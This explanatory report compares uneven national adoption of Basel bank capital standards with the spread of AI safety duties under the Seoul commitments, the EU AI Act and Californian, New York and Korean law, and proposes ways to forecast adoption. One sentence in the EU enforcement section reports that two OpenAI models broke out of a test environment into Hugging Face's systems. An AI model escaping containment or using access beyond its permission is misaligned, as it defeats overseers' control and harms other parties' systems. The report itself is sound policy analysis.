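# Uneven national adoption of shared AI safety standards and what banking regulation shows

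## Bank capital rules and the committee that sets them

Uneven adoption occurs when countries agree on a common standard and then turn it into domestic rules at different speeds, in different words, or not at all. This could happen to a shared safety standard for artificial intelligence. Suppose a group of governments agrees that companies must test their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release. No world legislature exists to enact that rule, so each government has to write its own version, under its own politics and with its own companies lobbying it. Bank regulators have been in this position since the 1980s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum standards for internationally active banks but has no power to make law. It publishes which standards each member has adopted and when, and since 2012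 its members have graded one another's rules. This has produced an unusually long and detailed public record of what countries do after agreeing to a standard.

### The capital ratio

A bank pays for its loans and securities partly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. The bank must repay depositors even if its loans go bad, but it doesn't have to repay shareholders, so losses fall on capital first. A bank with more capital is therefore less likely to fail and does less damage if it does. Banks tend to consider capital an expensive source of funding, and many would hold less of it than their supervisors want, so the law sets a minimum.

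Regulators state the minimum capital requirement as a ratio, which *Finalising Basel III* (Basel Committee, 2017) defines as regulatory capital divided by risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. A loan to a solid government gets a lower weight than a loan to a small company because it is safer.

Take a bank with $1,000 million of assets and $54 million of capital. The weights below are illustrative.

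| Asset | Amount ($m) | Fixed weight | Risk-weighted ($m) | Weight from the bank's model | Risk-weighted ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 | 20% | 80 |
| Company loans | 400 | 100% | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | | 320 |

With the fixed weights, the ratio is 54 ÷ 600, or 9%. The first Basel accord set a minimum of 8%, so the bank needs $48 million of capital and has $6 million to spare. If $10 million of company loans then default and nothing is recovered, capital falls to $44 million, risk-weighted assets fall to $590 million, and the ratio falls to about 7.5%. The bank is now in breach, although depositors have lost nothing. It has to raise a little over $3 million from shareholders or shed $40 million of company loans. The second option reduces lending, which is one reason capital rules attract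 political attention at home.

### Internal models and the output floor

Most banks in the world use the fixed weights set by supervisors, which is called the standardised approach. Some banks have permission to estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own internal models instead, and the last two columns of the table show how much that can matter. With the same borrowers and the same capital, the bank's risk-weighted assets fall to $320 million, its ratio rises to almost 17%, and its capital requirement at 8% falls from $48 million to $25.6 million.

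The Basel Committee accepts that banks' own models should measure risk more accurately than the standard weights supervisors set for all banks. But a bank that sets its own weights has an incentive to set them low, and for some assets, such as loans to borrowers who rarely default, there is too little data to build a reliable model. A range of studies found that risk-weighted assets differed between banks by more than the riskiness of their portfolios could explain.

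The Committee's remedy is the output floor, which stops a bank's total modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. For the bank in the table, that is 72.5% of $600 million, or $435 million, so the ratio is 12.4% and the requirement is $34.8 million. The floor rises in steps from 50% to 72.5% over five years. At 50% it would be $300 million, below the model's $320 million, so it would not affect this bank until the second year, when it rises to 55%.

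Countries had applied an older capital floor inconsistently, partly because they interpreted it differently and partly because it relied on Basel I calculations that many had stopped making. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* calls the new floor perhaps the most contentious part of the package and reports a year's delay while members argued over its level.

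### Three accords

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 after turmoil in currency and banking markets, notably the failure of the West German bank Herstatt. According to the Committee's official history, its first concern was that no bank should escape supervision by operating abroad. A 1975 paper divided responsibility for supervising these banks between the authorities of their home and host countries.

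The Committee later turned to bank capital, as the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s heightened fears that big international banks' capital ratios were falling as their risks grew. Members also wanted to remove the competitive advantage that banks gained from looser rules at home. Basel I, released in July 1988, addressed both concerns by requiring banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Virtually every country with active international banks introduced it, including countries with no seat on the Committee. A 1996 amendment covered market risk (the risk of losses on traded assets) and allowed banks to use internal models for the first time.

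Basel II, published in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended the use of models to ordinary lending. It also added two "pillars" to the minimum requirement: supervisors' review of each bank's own assessment of its capital needs, and public disclosure. Members adopted it on different timescales. A bank operating in several countries could need several supervisors to approve the same approach to measuring risk.

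Banks entered the crisis of 2007-09 with too much debt and too little ready cash. The first Basel III standards, issued in December 2010, dealt largely with the top half of the ratio. The minimum for Tier 1 capital, the better-quality kind, rose from 4% to 6% of risk-weighted assets, and at least three quarters of it had to be common shares and retained earnings. Basel III also added extra buffers, a requirement to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and a minimum leverage ratio. The leverage ratio ignores risk weights and requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of everything the bank is exposed to. If all its capital were Tier 1, the bank in the table would have a leverage ratio of 5.4%, whatever its model produced.

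Final Basel III, which the Committee published between 2017 and 2019, revised the bottom half of the ratio through new standardised weights, limits on models, and the output floor. The Committee first set a start date of 1 January 2022 and later moved it to 1 January 2023. Basel I was essentially one percentage and a short list of weights. Its successors are far longer and more technical, and national versions can differ on each added provision.

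### Membership and legal status

The Basel Committee (2001) listed thirteen member countries, all in western Europe or North America except Japan. After expansions in 2009 and 2014, it has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, according to its *Organisation and governance*. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, say the Committee covers over 90% of global banking assets.

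The figure of 28 overstates the number of separate rulebooks. The European Union and eight of its member states each have a seat, but all work from EU law. Russia's access to meetings is suspended, and the Basel Committee leaves it out of the adoption summary because the information on Russia dates from 2021. Counting the EU and its members once and excluding Russia leaves 19, the number of jurisdictions on the Committee's current review schedule.

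The Basel Committee's members are all central banks or supervisory agencies, and no parliament has a seat. Under the Committee's *Charter*, representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions, but this does not commit their countries. The Committee decides by consensus. It has no supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. Members instead undertake to implement the standards at home by the agreed date and to undergo reviews of their implementation. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter. A country that cannot copy the text literally should aim for the greatest possible equivalence.

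Lawyers call this kind of commitment soft law, meaning that it binds no one until a country turns it into domestic rules. Stefan Ingves, then the Committee's chairman, used the term himself. In *Basel III implementation*, Ingves (2014) borrowed an explanation from Jon Cunliffe of the Bank of England, that soft law works because countries recognise they can have a globally integrated capital market only if they agree on common minimum standards and carry them out. That seems right, but it accounts much better for why a country with international banks would want to adopt the accord in general than for why it would adopt a particular clause that hurts those banks.

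### How a standard becomes domestic law

In the United States, regulators write the rule under powers that Congress has already given them. These regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. All three are members of the Committee. They publish a proposal, take public comments, revise the text and adopt a final rule with an effective date. For example, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced a final rule on leverage capital in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 April 2026.

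Final Basel III has gone less smoothly. The agencies' first proposal, in July 2023, drew wide criticism for being stricter on banks than the Basel standard, according to Haas, Aguggia and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The agencies issued a replacement on 19 March 2026, with comments due by 18 June. In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), they presented it as both the last part of Basel III and a modest cut in large banks' overall capital requirements.

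In the European Union, the European Commission drafts banking legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, amend it and pass it. The legislation consists of a regulation, which applies directly across the Union, and a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law. The Union implemented Basel III by amending both, and the amendments appeared in its Official Journal in June 2024, according to ISLA's *Basel III*, a guide from a securities-lending trade association.

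The United States has been slower than Europe on final Basel III, even though the American agencies that negotiate the standard also write the rule, while in Europe the text passes through a parliament that had no part in the negotiations. Agencies can withdraw their own proposals and start again, and the American agencies did so with this one.

### Lag, divergence and arbitrage

Adoption lag is the time between the agreed deadline for a standard and the date a jurisdiction's binding rule takes effect. Final Basel III was due on 1 January 2023, but on 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress to expect a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

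Divergence is a difference in substance that makes a domestic rule weaker than the agreed standard. For example, the 2026 American proposal does not apply the 72.5% floor to market risk that banks still measure with their own models, according to *Basel III*, an analysis by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Stricter rules do not count as divergence. Ingves found that most jurisdictions had set some requirements above the global minimum, often in emerging economies where banks run higher risks. He also said that weaker rules come about when a regulator under pressure words a rule vaguely, puts it into a non-binding instrument, or hopes that nobody will notice the difference.

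Firms engage in regulatory arbitrage when they move or reshape an activity so that it falls under weaker requirements. For example, a bank might switch a portfolio from fixed weights to its own model because the model gives a lower number, or book a loan in a country where the weight is smaller.

A government can adopt a diluted version of a shared standard on time, or hold out for a faithful version and miss the deadline. A table of adoption dates alone would make the first choice look better than it is. Both choices create an opening for arbitrage because one country's requirements are lighter than another's, at least for a while.

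### Why the reviews began only in 2012

For most of its history, the Committee did not systematically check how countries had adopted its rules. In September 1993 it confirmed that the Group of Ten's big international banks met the Basel I minimum, but it was checking the banks' ratios, not whether each country had copied the rules faithfully. Otherwise, as Das and Byres describe it, the Committee left implementation to each jurisdiction's discretion and outside assessment to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Under Basel II, a Committee group worked on consistency by having supervisors share information and experience, according to a Committee speech carried in Finyear's *Basel III a roadmap to better banking regulation and supervision*.

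At the peak of the financial crisis, many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported, and the Basel Committee's analysis found a worrying degree of variability in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. A ratio of 9% reassures a foreign lender only if banks in both countries calculate it in roughly the same way. With Basel III due to start on 1 January 2013, the Committee's oversight body, made up of central bank governors and heads of supervision, endorsed the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in January 2012.

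The founding document, the Basel Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment programme*, set out three levels of assessment: whether members adopt the standards on time, whether their rules match the standards, and whether banks applying those rules reach consistent results. At the second level, officials from other members examine a country's rules, and one stated purpose of this peer review was to "provide peer pressure if needed". By April 2012, reviews of the European Union, Japan and the United States were under way, according to the Committee's *Progress report on Basel III implementation and procedures for conducting country reviews* (2012).

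Another reason for the reviews, according to Ingves, is that a published assessment can create pressure within a country for full implementation and offset the pressure from local banks. Das and Byres mention jurisdictions that resisted parts of Basel III on grounds of national interest as memories of the crisis faded, and others that found the assessments too mechanical. These are insiders' accounts, since Ingves chaired the Committee and Byres was once its secretary general. They explain why the reviews began better than they explain why nearly four decades passed without them. A plausible explanation for the delay is that peer review exposes every member to public criticism from the others, and before 2008 few members saw enough benefit in it to accept that.

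## Stating which AI commitment is being forecast and what counts as adoption

Forecasts about bank capital can refer to the public text of final Basel III, which has numbered paragraphs, a start date and a known list of members who undertook to adopt it. AI has no equivalent yet. Since 2023, governments and companies have produced at least half a dozen shared commitments with different signatories and contents, and most have no deadline. Whether Japan will adopt "the AI safety standards" depends on which ones are meant, since the answer is already yes for some and no for others. A forecaster therefore has to specify which commitment the question covers and whether a government counts as an adopter when it signs the commitment, introduces a bill or passes an enforceable law.

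### What companies have promised

The most specific promise about dangerous AI models comes from the companies that build them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company promises to assess the risks of its most capable models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

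The companies committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Such deadlines are rare among AI commitments. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the summit opened, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. This brought the total to twenty companies, of which eleven are American, three are Chinese, and the others are from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest models, have not joined.

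METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

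Publication is also the easiest part of the promise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, found the wording often too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would score 54% on the assessment, three times the current median.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI resembles the Seoul text but is backed by a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of such models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough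 to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, and it commits them to a written safety framework.

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline, and a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. None of the three Chinese companies in the Seoul group is on the Commission's list.

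Mistral shows why a forecaster should keep these lists apart. It accepted the Seoul commitments and signed the EU code, which calls for a framework, yet it appears on METR's list of companies without one.

### What governments have promised

Governments have promised less than the companies, and in vaguer terms. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that developers of the most capable models bear a particularly strong responsibility for their safety. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU affirmed their dedication to cooperating on AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the text.

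Ministers at Seoul went slightly further. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's note, describes a statement by 27 countries and the EU, but not China, that stated an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. Outsiders could check whether this happened, and the French summit ended without any such thresholds. No government at Seoul undertook to write the companies' promises into law, whereas Basel Committee members undertake to do this with the Committee's standards.

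Governments wrote the G7 code of conduct for companies to follow. G7 leaders agreed to it on 30 October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven voluntary actions for developers. These include testing models, especially before release, for risks such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and self-replication. They also include publishing reports on each significant new model and securing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

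The code has no deadline and allows jurisdictions to implement the actions "in different ways", so it's hard to see how a G7 government could breach it. By March 2026 a supporting group had grown to 66 countries and regions, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of CAIDP, an advocacy group that takes part in the process. A country's membership in the supporting group is very weak evidence of what its laws require.

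Only one of the commitments is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was not written to address biological weapons or AI models that escape human control.

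The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. China, India and South Korea have not signed. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three members and one further signatory must still ratify the treaty before it can take effect.

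Even then, its signatories would not all have accepted the same obligations. Each can choose how to deal with private companies, and the database records three different choices: Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's main chapters to private actors directly, Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on the AI Act. Most signatories have not yet declared their choice, so a forecast that counts ratification as adoption leaves open what the treaty would require of AI companies.

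The later summits moved away from safety. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. More than eighty countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 that focused mainly on access to AI and its economic benefits. Companies at that summit voluntarily promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel and the dialogue may influence what governments later agree to, but neither has produced a rule that a country could adopt.

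### Choosing one duty

None of these texts alone can stand in for Basel III. The Seoul commitments have the right content, but no state is a party to them. States are parties to the convention, but it contains little about dangerous capabilities. The Hiroshima code leaves governments free to do as they like.

A workable alternative is to take one duty from the companies' promises and identify which governments have made it law. The best candidate is the duty of developers of the most capable models to assess them for severe risks and manage those risks, which this report calls the severe-risk duty. It is the core of the Seoul commitments and also appears in the Hiroshima code. Several legislatures have now written a version of it, so there are cases of adoption to count.

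A drawback of this choice is that no government ever promised to enact the duty, so a country without it has broken no agreement. The forecast therefore predicts how an idea spreads through national laws, which is not quite what the Basel record measures. Forecasting ratification of the convention would be a closer legal parallel, but ratification has much less bearing on severe risks.

The exact wording of the commitment also affects which jurisdictions count as adopters. If the duty included publishing the safety framework, as the companies promised at Seoul, California's law would still qualify but the AI Act would not. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not make them publish a framework. The narrower wording would therefore exclude the EU, the jurisdiction most people think of first for AI regulation. The broader wording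 seems better for a first forecast, with publication recorded as a separate item.

A usable question specifies a jurisdiction, a duty, a stage of adoption, a date, and the document that will determine the answer. An example is "Will Japan have a binding rule containing the severe-risk duty in force by 31 December 2028, according to its official gazette?" These details let people who gave different probabilities agree afterwards on whether it happened.

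### A ladder of adoption

Countries adopt in stages, and each stage leaves different evidence:

1. **Endorsed.** The government has signed or publicly accepted the commitment.
2. **Drafted.** The government, a regulator or a legislature has published a bill or proposed rule that contains the duty. A speech promising a bill doesn't count.
3. **Final rule published.** Lawmakers or regulators have adopted the text, but companies do not have to comply yet.
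4. **In force.** Companies have to comply.
5. **Applied by firms.** Someone other than the companies has evidence that they do what the rule requires.

The middle three rungs resemble the categories the Basel Committee uses to track its members' rules. Adoption lag, as defined for bank rules, ends at the fourth rung.

Parts of the same law can reach a rung at different times. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, puts the Commission's proposal in 2021 and publication of the final law on 12 July 2024. But the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations, so the 2021 date doesn't apply to the drafting of the severe-risk duty.

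The fourth rung has the opposite problem of too many dates. The Act "entered into force" on 1 August 2024, which in EU law means only that the text exists as law. Its first bans applied from February 2025. The duties on providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as time for providers to work with the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI models. The definition of lag matches 2 August 2025, when the duties began to bind. The enforcement date is worth recording too, because a government could reach the fourth rung with a rule that nobody can enforce.

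In banking, the peer reviews stop at the fourth rung. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) does not require assessors to verify what banks do. Assessors may read a draft rule, but it counts only if the authorities finalise it by the cut-off date, two and a half to three months before the report is published. A country that corrects a rule during the review can still get credit if it gives banks a short transition, in principle no more than six months.

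### Seven tests of a binding rule

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. In some countries, banks treat supervisors' circulars and guidelines as law, while in others they feel free to ignore supervisors' guidance. Section 3.4 of the Handbook gives assessors seven criteria for deciding which documents count as binding. These criteria apply to AI with little change, and the table uses them to assess the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the Seoul commitments.

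| Test | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It belongs to a clear and transparent hierarchy of laws and rules | Pass: an EU regulation, directly applicable | Fail: an announcement outside any legal system |
| 2. It is public and easy to find | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Firms and supervisors see it as binding | Pass: the AI Office has sent formal requests under it | Fail: the text describes the commitments as voluntary |
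| 4. Courts would probably uphold it, with support from precedent | Probable pass, though enforcement is too new for much precedent | Fail: a court has no rule to uphold |
| 5. Firms understand the consequences of a breach, which have the same practical effect as under primary law | Pass: fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fail: no penalty |
| 6. Its language is clear and matches the agreed standard in substance and spirit | Partial: the duty is clear, but much of the detail is in a voluntary code | Partial: it is the standard, but loosely worded |
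| 7. Its substance should stay in force for the foreseeable future | Pass: the 2026 amendments did not postpone these rules | Fail: companies may change their approach if they explain why |

The Seoul commitments fail five of the seven criteria. They would fail them even if the companies kept every promise they made at Seoul, because a company's compliance does not mean that its home country has adopted anything.

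For the third test, a footnote directs assessors to consider whether firms believe that a breach would risk "the regulator's general displeasure", even without a specific sanction. A document with no penalties could therefore pass in a country where companies rarely defy a ministry. Japan and China may be such countries, so an assessor would need to interview companies there before ruling out their guidelines. The fifth test is harder for such a document to pass, because the consequences of a breach have to match those under primary law.

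The European approach has a weakness on the sixth test. Under the Handbook, the key elements of a standard should be in laws and regulations, with guidance used only for clarifications and questions of interpretation. In the EU, most of the detail on how to manage systemic risks is in the code of practice, which companies may decline to sign. The Parliament's timeline notes that the code doesn't give signatories a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. Only formal European technical standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. A Basel assessor would probably accept the Act as binding and record the missing detail for follow-up.

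### The legal position in December 2026

**European Union.** News in 2026 of a "delay to the AI Act" was accurate but easy to misread. The European Parliament approved an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council agreed to it at the end of that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

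One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. They published the first standard in October 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only gave itself more time.

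None of this postponed the severe-risk duty. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including the duty of providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

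Whether companies are applying the rules is much less clear. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breakout from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounts the episode and adds that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcement.

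**United States.** The federal government signed the Seoul Declaration and the Council of Europe convention under President Biden, but no federal statute contains the severe-risk duty. In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, however, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

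Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Transformer (2026), an AI policy newsletter, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation has become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto. All of this ranks below a published draft on the ladder.

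California and New York have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, contains similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state is placing oversight in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

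Congress could override both laws by statute, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but a court could suspend one by injunction. California could therefore move down the ladder, and a forecast about it should also include a probability for that.

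**United Kingdom.** The government hosted the first AI safety summit and co-hosted the second. It also runs a respected institute that tests models, largely by agreement with the companies. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but no statute contains the severe-risk duty.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year.

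Japan also has a national AI law, fully in effect since September 2025, but it does not count as adoption because it doesn't contain the duty. The law promotes AI research and use and expects companies to cooperate with government policy, but it has no penalties.

China's rules for public generative AI services have applied since August 2023. They require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion, and they restrict what a chatbot may say more tightly than any US rule does. But they mainly address unlawful content rather than the risks described in the Seoul commitments. India's governance guidelines, published in November 2025, rely on voluntary measures and existing law.

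| Jurisdiction | Main instrument and date | Position on the severe-risk duty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: model duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force |
| United States (federal) | No statute; signed the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed |
| California | Frontier AI transparency act: 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act: signed December 2025, effective 1 January 2027 | Final rule published |
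| United Kingdom | No statute; signed the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed |
| China | Generative AI measures: 15 August 2023 | Endorsed; binding rules mainly on other risks |
| Japan | AI promotion act: fully in effect 1 September 2025 | Endorsed; statute lacks the duty |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act: 22 January 2026 | In force, with fines on hold |
| India | Voluntary guidelines: November 2025 | Endorsed |

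### Who has adopted?

Excluding the two American states, the number of adopters among the other seven jurisdictions depends on what counts as adoption. All seven signed the Bletchley Declaration, and all but China joined the Seoul ministers' statement. Only the EU and South Korea have final rules, both already in force, and only the EU's carries a fine that the regulator is currently willing to impose. If adoption means that an outsider has verified what companies do, the safest count is zero, since the AI Office only began asking formal questions in August.

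Changing the commitment can also reverse the order of two countries. South Korea is three rungs above the United Kingdom on the severe-risk duty, but the United Kingdom has signed the Council of Europe convention and South Korea hasn't. A forecast that mixed the two measures would therefore be meaningless.

The United States is the hardest country to classify. It counts as having only endorsed the duty, yet most of the American companies in the Seoul group have their headquarters in California, where a version of the duty is law. Counting governments therefore understates adoption among the companies that matter most, but a count of companies would not show that the federal government could pre-empt the Californian law. It is better to list the federal government and the states separately and to forecast pre-emption as a separate event.

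The fourth rung is a sensible default for most purposes. The Basel reviews assess this stage, forecasters can confirm it from an official publication, and it excludes both purely symbolic signatures and bills that never pass. It will sometimes overstate the progress of a government that has passed a rule but does not intend to enforce it, so the enforcement date belongs in the next column.

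## Measuring how late countries adopt

A forecaster who has records of how late enough countries adopted past rules can calculate the share of countries that usually have a rule in force two, three or four years after the deadline, and use that share as the base rate for a new commitment. The Basel Committee publishes the necessary information every autumn. Its percentages need careful interpretation, though, because the list of members changes between editions and the Committee has moved some of its own deadlines.

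### Final Basel III in September 2026

The Basel Committee (2026) reports that by 30 September 2026, 3.75 years after the deadline of 1 January 2023, three quarters of its member jurisdictions had published all of its rules and 47% had put them all into force. In more than a quarter of member jurisdictions, the rules had been published but banks did not yet have to follow all of them.

Countries have adopted the parts of the package at very different speeds. The operational-risk rule covers losses from things like fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. The credit valuation adjustment (CVA) rule covers losses a bank takes when the other party to a derivatives contract becomes less creditworthy. The market-risk rule matters most to banks with large trading businesses.

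| Rule | In force, September 2025 | In force, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk, output floor | around 80% | around 85% |
| CVA | nearly 70% | nearly 70% |
| Market risk | nearly 40% | just over 40% |

In those twelve months, only three members published further rules, and the market-risk rule took effect in only one more jurisdiction. In September 2025, seven members had yet to draft at least one of the revised standards, and neither Türkiye nor India had any of them fully in effect, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025), an article on the trade news site Risk.net.

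### Which members the percentages count

The 2026 percentages are consistent with a total of 19 separate rulebooks across the Committee, excluding Russia's, since 9 of 19 is 47% and 14 of 19 is 74%. The Basel Committee (2025) still included Russia and referred to 27 members.

Dropping Russia from the count raises the percentages even if no country adopts a rule. If the new credit-risk rule was in force in 16 of 20 separate rulebooks in 2025, or 80%, removing Russia would make it 16 of 19, or 84%. The 2026 summary doesn't mention the credit-risk rule taking effect anywhere new, so the rise from 80% to 85% in the table may not include any new adopters.

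The treatment of the EU makes a bigger difference. In November 2020 only 12 of 27 members had the Committee's funding-ratio rule in force, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020). The same was true of its limits on large exposures to a single borrower and of its revised disclosure rules. Twelve out of 27 is 44%. But the 27 included nine countries that followed EU law, among them the United Kingdom, which was still in the transition period after Brexit. An annex to the same document gives the EU a single column, and on that basis the figure is 12 out of 19, or 63%. (This 19 includes Russia and treats the United Kingdom as part of the EU, so it is not the 19 of 2026.)

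Both figures are correct. The first describes how many countries have the rule, and the second describes how many lawmaking processes have produced it. The second is usually better for forecasting. When the EU adopts a banking regulation, eight Committee members adopt it on the same day, and counting them as eight independent decisions overstates the evidence.

The annex also shows that each rule had twelve adopters, but not the same twelve. Australia had the funding ratio and the exposure limits but not the disclosure rules, while Japan had the exposure limits and the disclosure rules but not the funding ratio. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia had all three. Forecasters should therefore be much less confident that a country will adopt the whole package than that it will adopt any particular rule in it.

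### Fast and slow rules

Members were much quicker to adopt the liquidity coverage ratio, the 30-day liquid-assets requirement in the first Basel III standards. It was due in January 2015, and the Committee had finished reviewing every member's version by October 2017. Since reviewers count only final rules, every member must have had one within about 2.75 years of the deadline. All 27 members had the requirement in force by November 2020.

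The funding ratio, a related rule, requires banks to fund their longer-term assets with money that is likely to stay available for at least a year. The same members agreed to it in the same period, yet the Committee did not finish reviewing their versions until December 2025, almost eight years after the deadline. Part of the delay came from the pandemic, which led the Committee to suspend its reviews in 2020, but several members also had no final rule to review.

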